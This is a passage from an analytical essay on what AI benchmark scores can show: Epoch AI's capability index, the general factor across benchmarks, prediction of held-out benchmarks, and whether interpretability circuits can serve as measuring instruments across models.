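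The formula gives each benchmark one difficulty and one slope for all models, so using it assumes measurement invariance. This matters most when two models have not taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, using models that have taken several benchmarks to link the benchmarks. Suppose that only A and B had taken both types of item in the earlier example. The second type is much harder than the first for A but easier for B. A new model that had taken only the second type would therefore seem more capable if A were the link than if B were. Epoch AI has many linking models, which should average out the peculiarities of individual models but not any that most of them share.

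We can be more confident about which of two models is ahead than about how far ahead it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post on y-axes replies that the intervals come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The objection seems right. If we stretched the upper part of the scale and changed the shape of the curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same. The data therefore give better reason to rank GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5 than to say that the gap between them is 85% as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

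Epoch AI also notes that a highly specialized model may receive a low score despite being very capable in its own domain, and that developers can make a model look better than it is by optimizing for particular benchmarks. Two models with the same index score can also have different strengths. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes its own composite index, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1. The two models could still have very different results on the benchmarks that make up the index, just as A and B do despite tying at 70%.

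### From a score to untested inputs

Suppose a company has used model A successfully on its own documents and is considering model B, which has the same benchmark score. If the benchmark were a random sample of the company's work, B's score would be enough to expect similar results. Benchmarks rarely are, so the company has to use A's success to predict B's. *AI Measurement Science* warns that a model's average accuracy on a dataset reveals little about why it succeeds or how its abilities generalize beyond the test.

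Two models with equal scores on one test can perform very differently on another. Nanda and colleagues' network would have scored the same on its training sums shortly before and after its late jump in accuracy on new sums. Anyone who inferred from those equal scores that the earlier version could answer new sums as well as the later one would have been wrong.

Evidence from language models supports projection more strongly. Zhu tested whether a model's results on eleven benchmarks predict its result on a twelfth, using a public leaderboard from July 2026. The data covered 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. For these, a prediction based on the average of the other eleven explained 77% of the variation in scores among configurations not used to fit the prediction. Summarizing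 the eleven results with three numbers instead of their average raised this to 81%.

The improvement was small and depended on the statistical method, and with methods based on decision trees the single average predicted better. Either way, a model's average is a good guide to its score on a benchmark left out of the average, and the prediction used no information about circuits. But the eleven benchmarks used to predict each of the four included the other three of the same type, and Zhu leaves open whether such predictions extend to real professional tasks.

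### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

A model's score on one benchmark helps predict its scores on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and the correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, as within one category. Factor analysis is a way to explain such correlations with a few hidden quantities. If there were only one, the correlation between two benchmarks would be the product of their correlations with it, so two benchmarks that each had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden quantity would have a correlation of 0.81 with each other.

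Most recent studies find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance in 156 models' results on 10 benchmarks. Zhu's first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the figure at about half, using a related technique on a larger collection with more gaps. The first component of human mental tests typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

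The number of smaller factors is less settled because it depends on the rule for deciding which to keep. At the other extreme, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors in 60 models, according to Zhu. The paper itself describes its analogy between models and human test-takers as mathematical rather than cognitive.

Models with separate mechanisms for different tasks could still produce a dominant factor, because a factor describes how scores vary across a population of models. A dominant factor therefore doesn't establish that one ability lies behind good results in every model, which would be evidence against Kim. Suppose that each model's mathematics score is *t* + *u* and its law score is *t* + *v*, where *t* is general progress, which is greater in later and larger models. The three variables are independent, and *u* and *v* each have a variance of 1. If *t* has a variance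 of 4, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, even if the circuits for mathematics and law have nothing in common. Among models released at about the same time, *t* varies less. If its variance is 0.25, the correlation falls to 0.2.

There is some evidence for this explanation. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing its effect from the scores lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no drop at all. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in an earlier leaderboard was largely a proxy for model size. Controlling for size removed that factor, and the resulting capability estimates predicted new benchmarks better than estimates from a method that doesn't separate capabilities from size.

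The factor may also depend on how developers build their models. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after developers began to specialize in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the drop may be due to chance, given so few models.

Epoch AI describes two explanations of the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. A second, weaker component in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent view. Models score high on it if they are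 good at carrying out tasks with software but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

People also choose which tests to run. Developers optimize for well-known benchmarks, which can make scores on them rise together. Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it follows the general factor. But outsiders don't know what was in a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it.

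Kim could accept a common factor under either explanation. He thought psychological regularities hold, to the extent that they do, because of regularities in the underlying mechanisms. So a pattern across models must be explained by how the models work or came about, and similar training could explain it, as in Block's reply to the jade argument. A common factor means that models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at law, but Kim would ask whether doing mathematics is the same property in each model. All models could improve together on every benchmark even if each added numbers in a different way.

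The factor shows that results for some general-purpose language models are a guide to others from the same period. If the contingent explanation is right, though, this depends on developers continuing to pursue the same goals, and we should expect it to fail for a model built with other priorities. I think the evidence slightly favours this explanation, but the date adjustment and the component associated with Claude are both too uncertain to settle the matter.

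### A circuit as a measuring instrument

Because a score doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it, one might try to measure a capability by examining the network's internals. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss does this by testing a network on its key frequencies alone, and it detected the growing ability to add earlier than an ordinary test could.

The same measure would fail on many other networks. A second network might add modulo 113 equally well with five other frequencies. If we kept only the first network's frequencies in the second network's scores, almost nothing would remain, and it would score no better than guessing. If networks chose five of the 56 frequencies at random, about six in ten would have none in common with the first network. We could correct for this by finding each network's own frequencies, but both networks would still have to add by rotation. No choice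 of frequencies would make the measure suitable for a network that had memorised its answers.

A measure based on the internal parts of one language model may not work for another. The 72 attention heads that track objects in Llama-7B do much the same job in three models fine-tuned from it, so a measure based on those heads could reasonably be used for all four. But a measure based on the previous-token heads that matter a lot in Pythia would be misleading for OLMo, where disabling them slightly improves performance. Even a measure based on the right circuit can mislead if something else in the model overrides that circuit, because it may detect an ability that no longer affects the model's answers.

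Before using a circuit to measure B, researchers would therefore have to repeat their interventions on B, and it would usually be easier to give B the ordinary test. A circuit would be more useful for a model that refuses to do arithmetic, since it gives no answers to score. The best evidence would probably come from the same model before its developers trained it to refuse. If the circuit's activity predicted which sums the earlier version got right, and the circuit behaved the same way in the later version, we would have good reason to think that the ability had survived. A circuit found only in a model from another family would give us much less reason to think so.
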